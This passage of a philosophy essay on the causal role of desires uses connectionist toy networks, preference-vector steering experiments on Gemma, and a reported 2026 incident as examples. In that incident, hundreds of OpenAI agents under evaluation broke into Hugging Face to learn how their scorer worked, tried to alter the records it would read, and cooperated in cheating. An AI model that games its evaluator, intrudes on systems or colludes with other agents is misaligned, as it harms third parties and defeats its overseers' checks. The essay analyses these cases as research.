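This keeps beliefs and desires but gives up what Davidson wanted from them. If Alice's desires are only patterns in how she behaves, both patterns are there on the morning she goes to the office, and it is hard to see what could make one of them the reason she went. The philosopher Andy Clark was willing to accept something like this. In a passage quoted in Stich's *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (1994), Clark rejects the idea that common sense is necessarily committed to beliefs and desires "as being straightforwardly causally potent". To avoid counting robots run by Martians as believers, he adds that a believer must be capable of conscious experiences involving its concepts and of judging that it has misapplied them. Stich objects that his cat could not make such judgments, yet many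 members of his family would insist that it has beliefs. More usefully, he adds that philosophers can't find out what ordinary people think by consulting themselves, and will have to do experiments.

Even if people do believe in propositional modularity and it is false, it doesn't follow that there are no desires. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but the planets exist. Ramsey and colleagues knew this, and argued that beliefs would be more like caloric, a fluid that scientists once thought was heat, because nothing in the new theory resembles them closely enough. They admitted that this was a judgment call. Soon afterward, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich went further and suggested that the claim that there are no beliefs is probably neither true nor false.

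### If Alice hadn't wanted to send e-mail

Clark had earlier offered a way to say which belief caused an action without finding a separate state for it. As Stich reports the proposal, a belief caused an action if the agent wouldn't have performed the action without it. Someone sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. He wouldn't have called if he hadn't believed there had been a crash, but he would have called even if he hadn't believed that cats have fur. By this test, the first belief caused the call and the second didn't, however the two are stored.

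Stich replies that Clark's test fails when another belief could have taken over. Suppose Clouseau draws his conclusion from his belief about the train, and his belief about the hotel plays no part. If he hadn't known about the train, he might well have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train wasn't a cause. The test has the same problem with Alice, since her desire to send e-mail could have taken over from her desire to see the assistant.

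The objection defeats the simple test, but it gives little support to the claim that there is no fact about which belief was active. The example assumes there is such a fact, because otherwise the test couldn't get it wrong. Backups can also mislead tests of this kind when no minds are involved. If a hospital's generator would start the moment the main supply failed, the ward would stay lit without the main supply, even though the main supply is lighting it now. An engineer can confirm this by disconnecting the generator before switching off the main supply. To do the same for Alice, we would have to remove her active desire while keeping the dormant one dormant, which nobody can do to a person.

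### Two desires on the same two units

It is easy to do in a small network. Suppose a network decides whether Alice goes to her office. It has two hidden units and an output unit that adds their values. When her desire to send e-mail is active, it adds 0.6 to the first hidden unit and 0.4 to the second. Her desire to see the assistant adds 0.4 to the first and 0.6 to the second. She goes if the output is above a threshold.

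| Active desires | Hidden units | Output | Threshold of 0.9 | Threshold of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 and 1.0 | 2.0 | Goes | Goes |
| E-mail only | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.0 | Goes | Stays |
| Assistant only | 0.4 and 0.6 | 1.0 | Goes | Stays |
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 | Stays | Stays |

Both desires use both units, so disabling either unit would weaken both desires. But each desire's contribution can be removed separately. If both desires are active, subtracting 0.6 from the first unit and 0.4 from the second lowers the output from 2 to 1, which is exactly what the desire to see the assistant would have produced alone.

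Forster and Saidel replied to the 1990 argument in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*. They take the argument's central idea to be that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. They offer a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple network in which a single representation can come or go although it is spread over the network. The invented network is also a counterexample, because when only the desire to send e-mail is active, both hidden units are active but the desire to see the assistant contributes nothing.

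Every possibility that common sense allows for Alice is therefore available. With a threshold of 0.9, she makes the same trip whether one desire is active or both are, but the hidden units have different values in each case. If both are active, either alone would have been enough. With a threshold of 1.5, she needs both, and Clark's test correctly counts each as a cause.

The network also shows how to repair the test. In one case, the threshold is 0.9, only the desire to send e-mail is active, and the other desire would become active if the first disappeared. Removing the first desire and letting the second take over leaves the output at 1, so Alice still goes. Removing the first while keeping the second inactive, as it actually was, brings the output to 0, so she stays home. If both desires are active, removing either one leaves the output at 1 and removing both brings it to 0, so each was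 enough on its own.

An observer can read the desires back from the hidden units only if there aren't too many desires. With two desires, the values 0.5 and 0.5 can mean only that both are active at half strength. But suppose Alice also wants to water her office plants, and this desire adds 0.5 to each unit. The same values could then mean that she is thinking only about the plants. Haybron (2000), in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, argues more generally that if there is a problem with explaining what a network did by particular items stored in it, the problem comes from storing many items on top of one another, not from spreading each item over many units. An observer who sees only the two hidden units can't tell these two cases apart, but one who also sees which inputs produced the values may be able to.

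### Where the addition breaks down

The example works neatly because the effects of the desires add. Suppose instead that a hidden unit can never go above 0.7. With both desires active, each unit has a value of 0.7, and the output is 1.4. Subtracting the e-mail desire's contributions of 0.6 and 0.4 leaves 0.1 and 0.3, a total of 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.9. This suggests that Alice would have stayed home without her desire to send e-mail. But if we run the network again without that desire, the units have values of 0.4 and 0.6, the output is 1, and she goes.

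So subtracting from the activations can give the wrong answer in a nonlinear network, where the response to two inputs together isn't simply the sum of the responses to each. Removing the desire earlier and rerunning the network gives the right answer, but this requires knowing what to remove, and the usual methods for finding it also assume a fair degree of additivity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports that most studies that match a network to a simpler algorithm use linear functions, because researchers expect networks to encode features linearly.

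Allowing any function would make it too easy to find a hidden encoding. Someone could list the pattern that each sentence produces in Network A and claim that 21, 75, 73 and 12 is how the network encodes that dogs have fur. The list would be accurate, but it would add nothing to what Ramsey and colleagues already knew. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) warns that looser rules for matching a system to an algorithm may let in too many claims about what the system represents. An encoding would undermine the 1990 argument only if changing the supposed belief or desire changed the network's behavior in the way that losing it should, and left the rest of its behavior the same.

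Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that matching directions or circuits inside language models to beliefs and desires is too fragile, and that researchers should base their interpretations on behavior. Behavior does help with Alice. If she walks past her assistant's open door and sits down at her computer, we have good reason to think she came for the e-mail, though she might have come to see him and then remembered an urgent message. When either desire would have produced the same trip, we can't tell from the trip alone which one did, but in the small network we can tell from the hidden units.

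The table describes only active desires. While Alice is asleep, both hidden units are at 0, and her standing desires must lie in the weights that would produce the right values when she wakes and thinks about her day. Ramsey and colleagues' argument has most force when applied to these standing desires. In the example so far, each desire could have its own pair of weights leading into the hidden units. The two desires would then share units but be stored separately, so a critic could fairly say that the standing desires in the example aren't really distributed.

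The weights can overlap too. Suppose there are two input units. Thinking of an unanswered message sets both to 1, while thinking of a question for the assistant sets only the first to 1. The hidden units then compute:

first hidden unit = 0.4 × first input + 0.2 × second input

second hidden unit = 0.6 × first input − 0.2 × second input

As before, the message produces 0.6 and 0.4, and the question produces 0.4 and 0.6. To remove Alice's standing desire to see the assistant, someone can set the weights from the first input to 0 and 0, and the weights from the second input to 0.6 and 0.4. The question then produces nothing, while the message still produces 0.6 and 0.4. This removes only one of the two desires, even though it changes all four weights.

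This stops working when the network has more to store. Suppose thinking of her dentist sets only the second input to 1. With the original weights, this adds 0.2 to one hidden unit and subtracts 0.2 from the other, so it has no effect on where Alice goes. After the change, it adds 0.6 and 0.4, and with a threshold of 0.9 she sets off for the office whenever she thinks of her dentist. No other choice of weights would avoid this kind of side effect, because the inputs for the message are the sum of the inputs for the question and the dentist. In a network that only adds, changing the response to one of the three also changes the response to at least one of the others.

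Network A is similarly crowded, with only four hidden units for 16 sentences built from a few overlapping codes. Its nonlinear units give it some ability to treat sentences separately, but probably not much. Large language models have far more units but also far more to store, so only experiments can show whether anyone can remove one of their standing tendencies without disrupting others.

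## Changing a character trait inside a language model

Researchers have begun to test whether they can change one tendency of a language model without changing the others. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it produces a long list of numbers called activations, which it revises in dozens of layers. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per activation, so that any change to the activations is a movement in some direction. Researchers look for directions that correspond to traits.

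*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a simple way to find the direction for a trait, called difference in means. Suppose a model has only two activations, which average 3 and 1 when it flatters users and 1 and 2 when it is frank. The difference, 2 and −1, is the direction for flattery. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model runs should produce more flattery, and subtracting it should produce less. This is called activation steering. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy, and used them to predict and steer what models did.

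A sycophantic model may only have a habit of agreeing, without wanting anything. A 2026 experiment comes closer to studying desire because it starts from what a model chooses.

### Choosing between two tasks

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Google's open model Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time and let it choose which to do. The 6,000 tasks ranged from competition mathematics and fiction to requests for help with scams. They calculated a score for each task from these choices, which was high if the model usually chose the task. They then looked for a formula that predicted the score from the model's activations just after it read the task. The formula multiplies each of 5,376 activations by its own weight and adds up the results. They call this list of weights the preference vector.

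The predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the scores of new tasks, where 1 would be perfect. For topics the researchers left out when fitting the formula, the correlation was 0.83.

Gemma avoids most harmful tasks, so the formula might have predicted its choices by detecting only what a task was about. To test this, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed the model's preferences. When they told Gemma to play a cruel character, its choices and the formula's predictions both shifted toward harmful tasks. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than similar harmless ones with the default assistant, but 1.15 points higher with the cruel character. The scores from a comparison formula, based on another model's encoding of the same text, did not reverse. The reversal was clean only in Gemma, and only when the researchers took the activations from the end of a reply.

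In the main experiment, the researchers added the preference vector to Gemma's activations for the words of one task and subtracted it from those for the other while Gemma read the pair. The changes were at most 6% of the average size of the activations in that layer. Gemma chose a task about 99% of the time when they added the vector and about 1% when they subtracted it. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

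Steering only one of the two tasks moved the choice about half as far as steering both. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector from one could make Gemma avoid that task completely, but adding the vector made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest the increase was small because Gemma already valued most harmless tasks highly.

The method failed on Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model from Alibaba. The formula predicted Qwen's preferences even better than Gemma's, but steering moved its choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma. According to *BACH-V* (2026), which steers models along directions for human values, researchers can insert a concept using the same direction they use to detect it. Qwen seems to be a counterexample, though Gilg and colleagues tested only ten pairs of tasks and a few ways of steering. Perhaps the direction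 in Qwen correlates with its preferences without causing its choices, just as the electrical conductivity of Block's metal rod rose with the heat but didn't set off the bomb.

### What the steering changed

Steering did not change Gemma's weights. Without the added vector, the model would choose between the next pair of tasks as it had before, so its standing disposition to choose some tasks over others was intact. Similarly, the smell of fresh bread can make a man want a roll he would otherwise have ignored, without changing his tastes.

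The intervention changed how favorably the model represented a particular task while processing the prompt. The vector seems to represent a favorable judgment rather than any particular goal, while the rest of the activations determine what is being judged and who is judging it. In conversations with the cruel character, adding the vector made the replies more cruel and raised their average rating for evil from 3.14 to 4.9. With the default assistant, the rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale.

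If Gemma wants to write a poem, no single part of the model needs to represent that desire. The desire would depend on the model's representation of the poem and its favorable evaluation of the poem. The model also uses that representation to write the lines, and it uses the same scale of evaluation to judge other tasks. Such a desire is distributed, but researchers can strengthen or weaken it by changing only the evaluation of the poem.

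The change ends with the conversation, but until then it can keep affecting what the model writes. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that a language model stores some of its results for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. A change to Gemma's activations for the word "poem" can therefore still affect its reply many tokens later.

The distinction between changing activations and changing weights blurs if the steering is permanent. Suppose a unit doubles its input, and a program always adds 3 to the result. Together they behave exactly like a unit that doubles its input and has a built-in bias of 3. If an operator adds the same vector to the activations for every token in every conversation, the system as a whole acquires a new standing disposition, and the vector is part of that disposition's basis.

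When Gilg and colleagues steered on every token, they caused wide side effects that a user who wanted a chatbot to like poetry more would not want. Adding the vector raised the share of harmful requests that Gemma carried out from 0% to 65%, and led the model to turn down some ordinary work as beneath it. Subtracting the vector made it refuse harmless requests because of dangers it had invented.

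Training changes a model's weights. According to *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), training needs large datasets and a lot of computation, whereas researchers can extract a steering vector from examples and add it while the model runs. But training can change what a model is disposed to do even when nobody is intervening.

Gilg and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen on 1,485 examples to make it a sadist. Afterward it chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs, while its scores on two tests of general ability stayed within about a point of the original's. The formula fitted to the original model did not predict the sadist's preferences (the correlation was −0.10), as it should have if training had only moved harmful tasks up the same scale. A formula fitted to the sadist did no better on the original model, with a correlation of 0.05. When prompts made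 Gemma play different characters, such correlations were typically between 0.4 and 0.7.

Training doesn't always have this result. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a formula fitted to the ordinary model carried over, at least partly, to all eleven trained characters tested. The difference might be due to the model, the character or the training. For now, someone who has steered a trait in one model can't assume that training would change it in the same way.

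Steering on the words of a task changed a passing state through which Gemma's disposition operates, while training the sadist changed the basis of the disposition and, with it, the disposition. Steering experiments of this kind are evidence about an occurrent desire, but weaker evidence about a standing desire, whose basis is in the weights.

### Swapping values between two runs

Steering can show that a direction affects a choice, but not its role in the computation between the prompt and the choice. Causal abstraction is a theory for testing claims about that role. It defines when a simple causal model, with a few understandable variables, correctly describes a complicated system. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) extended the theory to variables spread over overlapping sets of units, which is how neural networks usually seem to encode things.

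*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the theory with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task is to judge whether two pairs of pictures are alike in being matched or mismatched. The answer is yes if both pairs match (two diamonds and two smiling faces) or if neither does (a diamond with a circle and a smile with a frown). If only one pair matches, the answer is no.

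Suppose we suspect that a network solves the puzzle by checking each pair and then comparing the results. We can test this as follows:

1. Write down the high-level model. It has one variable for whether the first pair matches, one for whether the second pair matches, and one for the answer.
2. Propose a pattern of activations in the network that corresponds to each variable.
3. Run the network on two different puzzles, and copy the value of one variable from the second run into the first.
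4. Work out what the high-level model would answer after the same swap, and check whether the network gives that answer.

Suppose that in the first run the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. In the second run, only the second pair matches, so the answer is again no. Researchers then copy the value for the first pair from the second run into the first. According to the high-level model, neither pair now matches, so the answer should be yes. If the network now answers yes, after answering no to both puzzles, this is good evidence that it was tracking the first pair separately. Researchers repeat the swap with many puzzles and count how often the network gives the same answer as the high-level model. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that they usually aim for an approximate fit with large language models.

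The variables don't have to be stored in separate units. For example, the values for two pairs could each be 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, with one unit holding their sum and another holding the first minus the second. In the first run, the values are 1 and 0, so the units hold 1 and 1. In the second, the values are 0 and 1, so the units hold 1 and −1. To change only the first pair's value in the first run from 1 to 0, we have to set both units to 0. Copying either unit from the second run wouldn't do this. Instead, we have to recover the two values from the units, replace the first with its value from the second run, and compute the units again.

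Geiger and colleagues report that, in networks trained on the puzzle, nobody could match the high-level variables to separate groups of units. They also report that a simple rotation of the activations, which mixes the units in fixed proportions, was enough to reveal the variables.

Gilg and colleagues ran a related test on Gemma. Suppose Gemma prefers writing a poem to doing sums, so it chooses the second task when the prompt lists the sums first. The researchers copied the activations at the end of one prompt into a run with the same tasks in the opposite order. If the activations from the sums-first prompt encode the choice of the second task, Gemma should choose the sums when they are copied into the poem-first run. Gemma's choice reversed in 57% of 9,611 runs.

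When they copied one layer at a time, the choice reversed more than half the time in layers 28 to 34, but hardly ever before layer 25 or from layer 35 on. Steering on the words of the tasks had worked best earlier, in layers 17 to 26. This fits a simple causal model in which Gemma evaluates the tasks, then settles on one, then acts on that decision. The decision includes more than the chosen task's position, since in a smaller test, copying the activations into a prompt about two unrelated tasks lowered the reversal rate from about 84% to about 31%.

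A more direct test of desire would change Gemma's evaluation of a single task. Researchers could run Gemma once as a character who loves poetry and once as a character who doesn't, then copy only its evaluation of the poem from one run to the other. If Gemma then chose to write the poem exactly when the high-level model predicts it would, that would be better evidence of a desire to write it than the steering alone.

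### Matches that are too easy to find

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm that solves it if researchers may convert activations into variables however they like. The assumptions include that no layer loses information about the input and that the network is big enough to fit the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues also found matches in networks that could not do the task. In one task, a language model reads that Ann and Ben found a mango and that Ben gave it to someone, and it should continue with "Ann". The high-level model has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a sufficiently flexible conversion, 100% of swaps gave the right result, even in language models whose weights were still random. Those models had learned nothing, so it would be absurd to explain their behavior by this algorithm.

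With the same freedom, a critic of Ramsey and colleagues could find a hidden encoding of "wants to please the user" in a network that has never interacted with a user.

Geiger and colleagues reply by separating implementation from explanation. They accept that a network implements any algorithm that matches it in this way, because we can use the match to control the network. But they don't think every such match explains what the network does. We usually want to predict how a system will behave in cases we haven't seen, and we can't do that with a contrived match. Sutter and colleagues themselves found evidence of this when a flexible conversion failed on names they hadn't used to fit it.

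The preference vector does much better by this standard. Its formula is only a weighted sum, and it predicted preferences on topics not used to fit it. After Gilg and colleagues removed the vector from the activations, they could still fit other formulas that worked about as well on familiar topics but poorly on new ones. A test on new topics can therefore distinguish a general preference from a collection of facts about particular topics.

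Restricting researchers to weighted sums doesn't fully solve the problem. Sutter and colleagues found that even conversions limited to weighted sums sometimes solved a task more accurately than the network did, which suggests that the conversion had itself learned part of the task. Some networks may also encode their preferences in a way that no weighted sum can capture. A researcher who needs a more complicated conversion should show that it predicts choices in new situations.

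### Pushing a model into unnatural states

A surgeon can make a patient's arm move by stimulating the brain with an electrode, but this doesn't show that the arm usually moves for that reason. Steering might likewise put a model into a state that it never reaches by itself.

Strong steering does seem to do this. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models a steered model's loss of general usefulness as the result of its activations leaving the range the rest of the network can handle. When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma on every token at 10% of the usual size of its activations, 97% of its replies were incoherent. The 99% result came from weaker steering, and the replies were still mostly coherent, although the researchers chose that limit after looking at the results.

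Swapping is less open to this objection because it uses values that the network produced on real inputs. In the puzzle, the swap leaves both units at 0, just as two mismatched pairs would. The reversals of Gemma's choice are therefore useful evidence in addition to the steering. But a swap can combine values that never occur together, so researchers need to check whether some ordinary input would produce the resulting state.

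Removing a direction is another way to test whether a model normally relies on it. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), if a direction reliably controls a behavior, adding it should produce the behavior and removing it should suppress the behavior.

The preference vector passes the first test but fails the second. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from Gemma's activations for every token, only 1% to 2% of the model's choices changed, even in the layer where steering worked best. Removing a random direction changed 4% to 25% of the choices.

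They think it more likely that the computation behind the choice is spread over enough other directions to continue without this one. They also allow that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter. That second explanation is hard to reconcile with the results for the random directions, since each of those was also a single direction. If the first explanation is right, the other directions are a backup, like the hospital's generator. To find out how much the model relies on the preference vector, researchers would have to remove those other directions too, without destroying the model's ability to understand the tasks.

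### Feathers and flight

Friedman and Duede argue for starting from behavior, and they borrow an argument from neuroscience. Critics in that field pointed out that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Once we know that birds fly by flapping their wings, we can ask what feathers contribute. Friedman and Duede argue that we likewise need to know what a model does in many kinds of conversation before we can say what an internal direction is for.

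They mainly object that inner evidence often fits several mental states equally well. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance and belief would both guide what she says in court, so a formula that detects what she treats as true there could not tell them apart. Whether she would leave her children with him would be better evidence of what she believes.

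A similar rival explanation is that the preference vector makes a task stand out without making it more attractive, as bold type does on a menu. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled this out. They did test whether the vector only makes the model follow the character in its prompt more closely. If so, steering the cruel character should always have pushed it toward harmful tasks. Instead, it chose whichever task the researchers steered it toward, including helpful ones.

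Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. To test whether the vector only makes tasks stand out, researchers could add it to the poem and ask Gemma whether it would rather avoid the poem or the sums. Gemma should name the sums if the vector makes the poem more attractive, but the poem if the vector only makes it stand out. This tests behavior, as Friedman and Duede want, but it requires intervening on the activations.

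Their criticism is therefore a good reason to combine the two kinds of evidence. They accept that inner methods may produce important results, though they don't think these will be the largest part of the explanation. The preference vector isn't purely inner evidence, because Gilg and colleagues derived it from thousands of choices.

The criticism has more force against the claim that models have desires like ours. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) discusses experiments in which Anthropic found representations of 171 emotion concepts in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The representations affected what Claude wrote, but the paper argues that they did not reorganize its attention, decision speed or motivation the way emotions do in animals. Someone who thinks desires must direct attention or bring pleasure could object to the preference vector on similar grounds. On the dispositional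 theory, it matters more whether Gemma would also take steps to get the task it prefers, such as asking for it when the prompt doesn't offer it.

### The want and the pattern of activations

Suppose that further experiments answer all these objections, and that changing Gemma's evaluation of a poem reliably changes its choice as a desire to write the poem should. This would show that a desire can have its own effect on behavior even if it is based on thousands of activations that also have other functions. It would count against Ramsey and colleagues, who doubted that networks of this kind could have separately active beliefs and desires.

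Changing Gemma's choice by changing its activations would not refute the impotence thesis. Prior and colleagues could say that the changed activations, not the desire, caused the new choice. No experiment of this type could prove them wrong, because nobody can change how favorably Gemma represents a poem without changing the model's activations. Armstrong would say that the desire is the pattern of activations, and Kistler would say that it is a property of the whole network that depends on those activations. All three would predict the same choices after any steering, swapping or removal.

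The failed attempt to remove Gemma's preferences bears more directly on List and Menzies's account, which depends on whether the behavior survives slight changes in the desire's basis. Removing the preference vector changed the activations, but Gemma kept choosing the same tasks, as we would expect if its preferences had survived the loss of one part of their basis.

However, the main evidence that the preferences survived is that the choices stayed the same, which is what the preferences are supposed to explain. Researchers would need evidence of the preferences from other behavior. For example, they could remove the vector and ask Gemma how willing it is to do each task, or see which tasks it asks for when it has no list to choose from. If its answers still matched its old preferences, there would be good reason to say that it chose the poem because it wanted to write it, and that it would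 have chosen it even if its activations had been somewhat different.

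## A planned party and a break-in: explaining what language agents did by what they wanted

Gemma chose between two tasks that researchers gave it. A language agent has much more freedom, because a program built around its language model lets it keep notes on what it has done and take many steps in a row, such as searching for information, writing files and sending messages. In 2023, a character in a simulated town organized a Valentine's Day party, and its goal of doing so was written in a file that researchers could read. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems. Nobody had given them that goal, so investigators had to infer what the agents wanted from their actions and writing.

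### A goal written in a file

Park and colleagues built the town, Smallville, and ran its characters on the language model GPT-3.5. Each character started with a short description of its job, relationships and goals. As a character moved around, the program added sentences about what the character saw to its memory file. Each day the program fed the important memories to the model, which wrote a plan, and the character followed the plan unless something happened that called for a change.

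One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recount that this character met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its planning. They think the best candidate for its desire is the presence of a suitable sentence in its memory. This would meet Fodor's requirement of an explicit representation that the machine reads. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that these agents have a language of thought, which is English.

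Someone could test the explanation by deleting the sentence before the model wrote its first plan. The weights and the rest of the program would stay the same, but the character would have no reason to invite anybody. Deleting the sentence a week later might change nothing, because by then the memory file would also contain plans for the party and records of who was coming, and the model could infer the goal from those.

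The sentence leads to invitations only together with the model's weights. But this character's neighbors ran on the same model without the sentence, so the sentence explains why this character planned the party and they didn't.

Armstrong could say that the desire is the stored sentence, in a system that reads it, so the desire caused whatever the sentence caused. He would have to add that if another character had the same goal written in French, its desire would be a different sentence. Jackson and Pettit could say that the electrical charges storing the letters produced the behavior, while the desire ensured that some text or other would steer the model toward a party.

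On List and Menzies's account, if the character would have organized the same party after reading "You'd love to get everyone together on February 14", its goal, rather than the exact sentence, made the difference. If only the original wording worked, perhaps because the word "planning" set off a habit of making lists, the exact sentence would be the better explanation.

Dretske's account gives the oddest answer. Someone put the sentence in the file because they wanted a character with this goal, so that person's wish was the structuring cause of the invitations, just as the friend's wish for a cooler house explained why warmth opened the garage door. No reward had taught the character to plan parties, so on this account its own desire was not a structuring cause of its behavior.

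These disagreements hardly matter to someone who wants to cancel the party, since all the accounts recommend deleting the sentence.

### Why the agents broke in

While OpenAI was testing its agents on cybersecurity tasks, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack was not part of their tasks, and many recognized this. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions.

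METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different answer. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. They judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked.

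Part of the evidence is a count of the motives an AI model identified in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model could assign several motives to each agent. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or credentials, 44 as exploring to see what turned up, and 21 as wanting to help other agents.

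Nearly all the agents had both leading motives, so we can't tell from these counts which mattered more. When the model picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR adds that these two were often hard to tell apart. An agent might have wanted the records of other attempts for what they could reveal about the scorer.

The agents' circumstances are better evidence. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and within hours they had found another way to work out the answers. But they believed the scorer would read a record of their actions and reject any answer obtained by cheating. Agents in this position had much more use for information about the scorer than for stolen answers.

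Their belief was false, because OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had. On Stalnaker's definition of desire, the mistake doesn't count against METR's explanation, any more than the coffee in the blue tin showed that Nora didn't want tea. But it suggests that the agents wanted to learn about the scorer only as a means to passing. If someone had convinced them that only the answer counted, they should have lost interest in the scorer.

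Wanting to pass doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ended their own runs early, or risked failing, so that others could learn about the scorer. One that still had a very large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This agent believed its earlier cheating had already spoiled its chances, so it may have had little to lose. But METR also found that agents freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and it didn't notice any agents leaving the shared work to others.

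Many agents may simply have copied the others. METR found that they often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and one justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". If an agent copied the others and then wrote down their reason as its own, its reasoning would look much like that of an agent that really wanted to know about the scorer.

### Whether a language agent has desires

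On the dispositional theory, whether any of these motives is a desire depends on whether agents act in the pattern that a desire requires. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that recent coding agents seem to act this way. Such an agent breaks a goal into smaller ones, writes and tests programs, and tries something else when a plan fails. We can naturally explain this by what the agent wants and what it believes about the program so far. The agent acts mainly by producing text, but that doesn't matter much, since a person who could act only by typing would still want things.

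Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless find the evidence inconclusive. An agent's user sets its goals, and the agent often starts each session with no memory of the last one. Its training, its instructions and the latest request may also push it toward different behavior. They think the most serious problem is that slightly rewording a request can make a model behave very differently. By contrast, if Nora wants tea, she will say yes whether her boyfriend asks "Fancy a cup?" or "Would you like a cup?"

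The worry about who sets the goals seems weak. A travel agent whose client asks for a flight to Lisbon comes to want to find one. Stalnaker's definition doesn't require a desire to start with the person who has it. The OpenAI agents also took up an aim that no user had given them, even if only as a means to passing.

The instability is harder to dismiss. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own desires, so that a model playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. They also suggest that one stable desire, such as the desire to please the user, might lead to different behavior in different conversations. This second suggestion could fit almost anything a model does, unless we have separate evidence of what the model thinks will please people. The 100 agents in METR's sample are also weaker evidence about stability than 100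 independent agents would be, because they had similar instructions and were in contact with the same group.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue from interpretationism, the view that a system has desires if and only if attributing desires to it explains its behavior well. They judge an explanation by how accurate it is, how many situations it covers, and how easily people can derive predictions from it. "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" is easy to use, but it doesn't specify when apples want to fall. If a woman buys coffee because she wants some, we can predict that she will stop after a few cups and may want more tomorrow. An explanation in terms of atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict when she will next want coffee.

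By these standards, METR's explanation does fairly well. It is easy to use, and it explains much more than the break-in. The agents also ran experiments to find out how the scorer worked and looked for ways to alter the records they thought it would read. One leading agent hoped the attack would reveal a connection to its own task, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found none. We would expect this if it wanted to pass, although its run may simply have ended.

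Another of Lederman and Mahowald's arguments concerns names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person, and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, sat on the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed. This seems to be Robespierre. On a standard theory, a new name refers to someone only if whoever introduces it intends it to. Nobody had used this name for Robespierre before, so the model itself seems to have had that intention.

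They consider whether the intention could have come from the model's creators, users or readers, and find difficulties with each option. But a skeptic could deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone, a reply they have some sympathy with. Even if the argument works, it shows only that the model intended something. Someone who says that GPT-4 wanted to keep Robespierre's identity secret still needs evidence about what GPT-4 would do to keep it secret.

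### "It only predicts the next word"

A common objection is that a language model only multiplies and adds numbers to calculate which word is likely to come next. These calculations account for every word an agent produces, including the commands used to attack Hugging Face, and so seem to leave nothing for its wants to explain.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, reply that an argument of this kind must meet two conditions. The explanation by prediction must be incompatible with the explanation by wants, and it must be the better of the two.

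The two explanations don't seem to compete. Neurons account for Nora's movements much as arithmetic accounts for a model's words, and most people don't conclude that she never wanted tea. Someone who concludes from the arithmetic that a model wants nothing has to say the same about people or explain the difference. Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers do think explanations by neurons rule out explanations by wants. They quote Fodor, who thought that if his wanting weren't literally responsible for his reaching, "it's the end of the world".

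This reply puts models and people in the same position, but it doesn't show that desires cause behavior in either. Prior and colleagues could accept the comparison and say that Nora's desire and the agents' desires are equally causally impotent. The complaint about multiplication would then not be a special problem for AI.

The objection can also appeal to training, since a model trained only to predict the next word may seem able to do nothing else. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that predicting the next word covers a great many tasks. For example, a network could learn to reason in order to predict what comes after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". Goldstein and Levinstein similarly suggest that a network may come to represent the world because doing so helps it predict text.

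Their evidence includes a network that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program used the network's activations to guess whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The network had apparently learned to keep track of the board.

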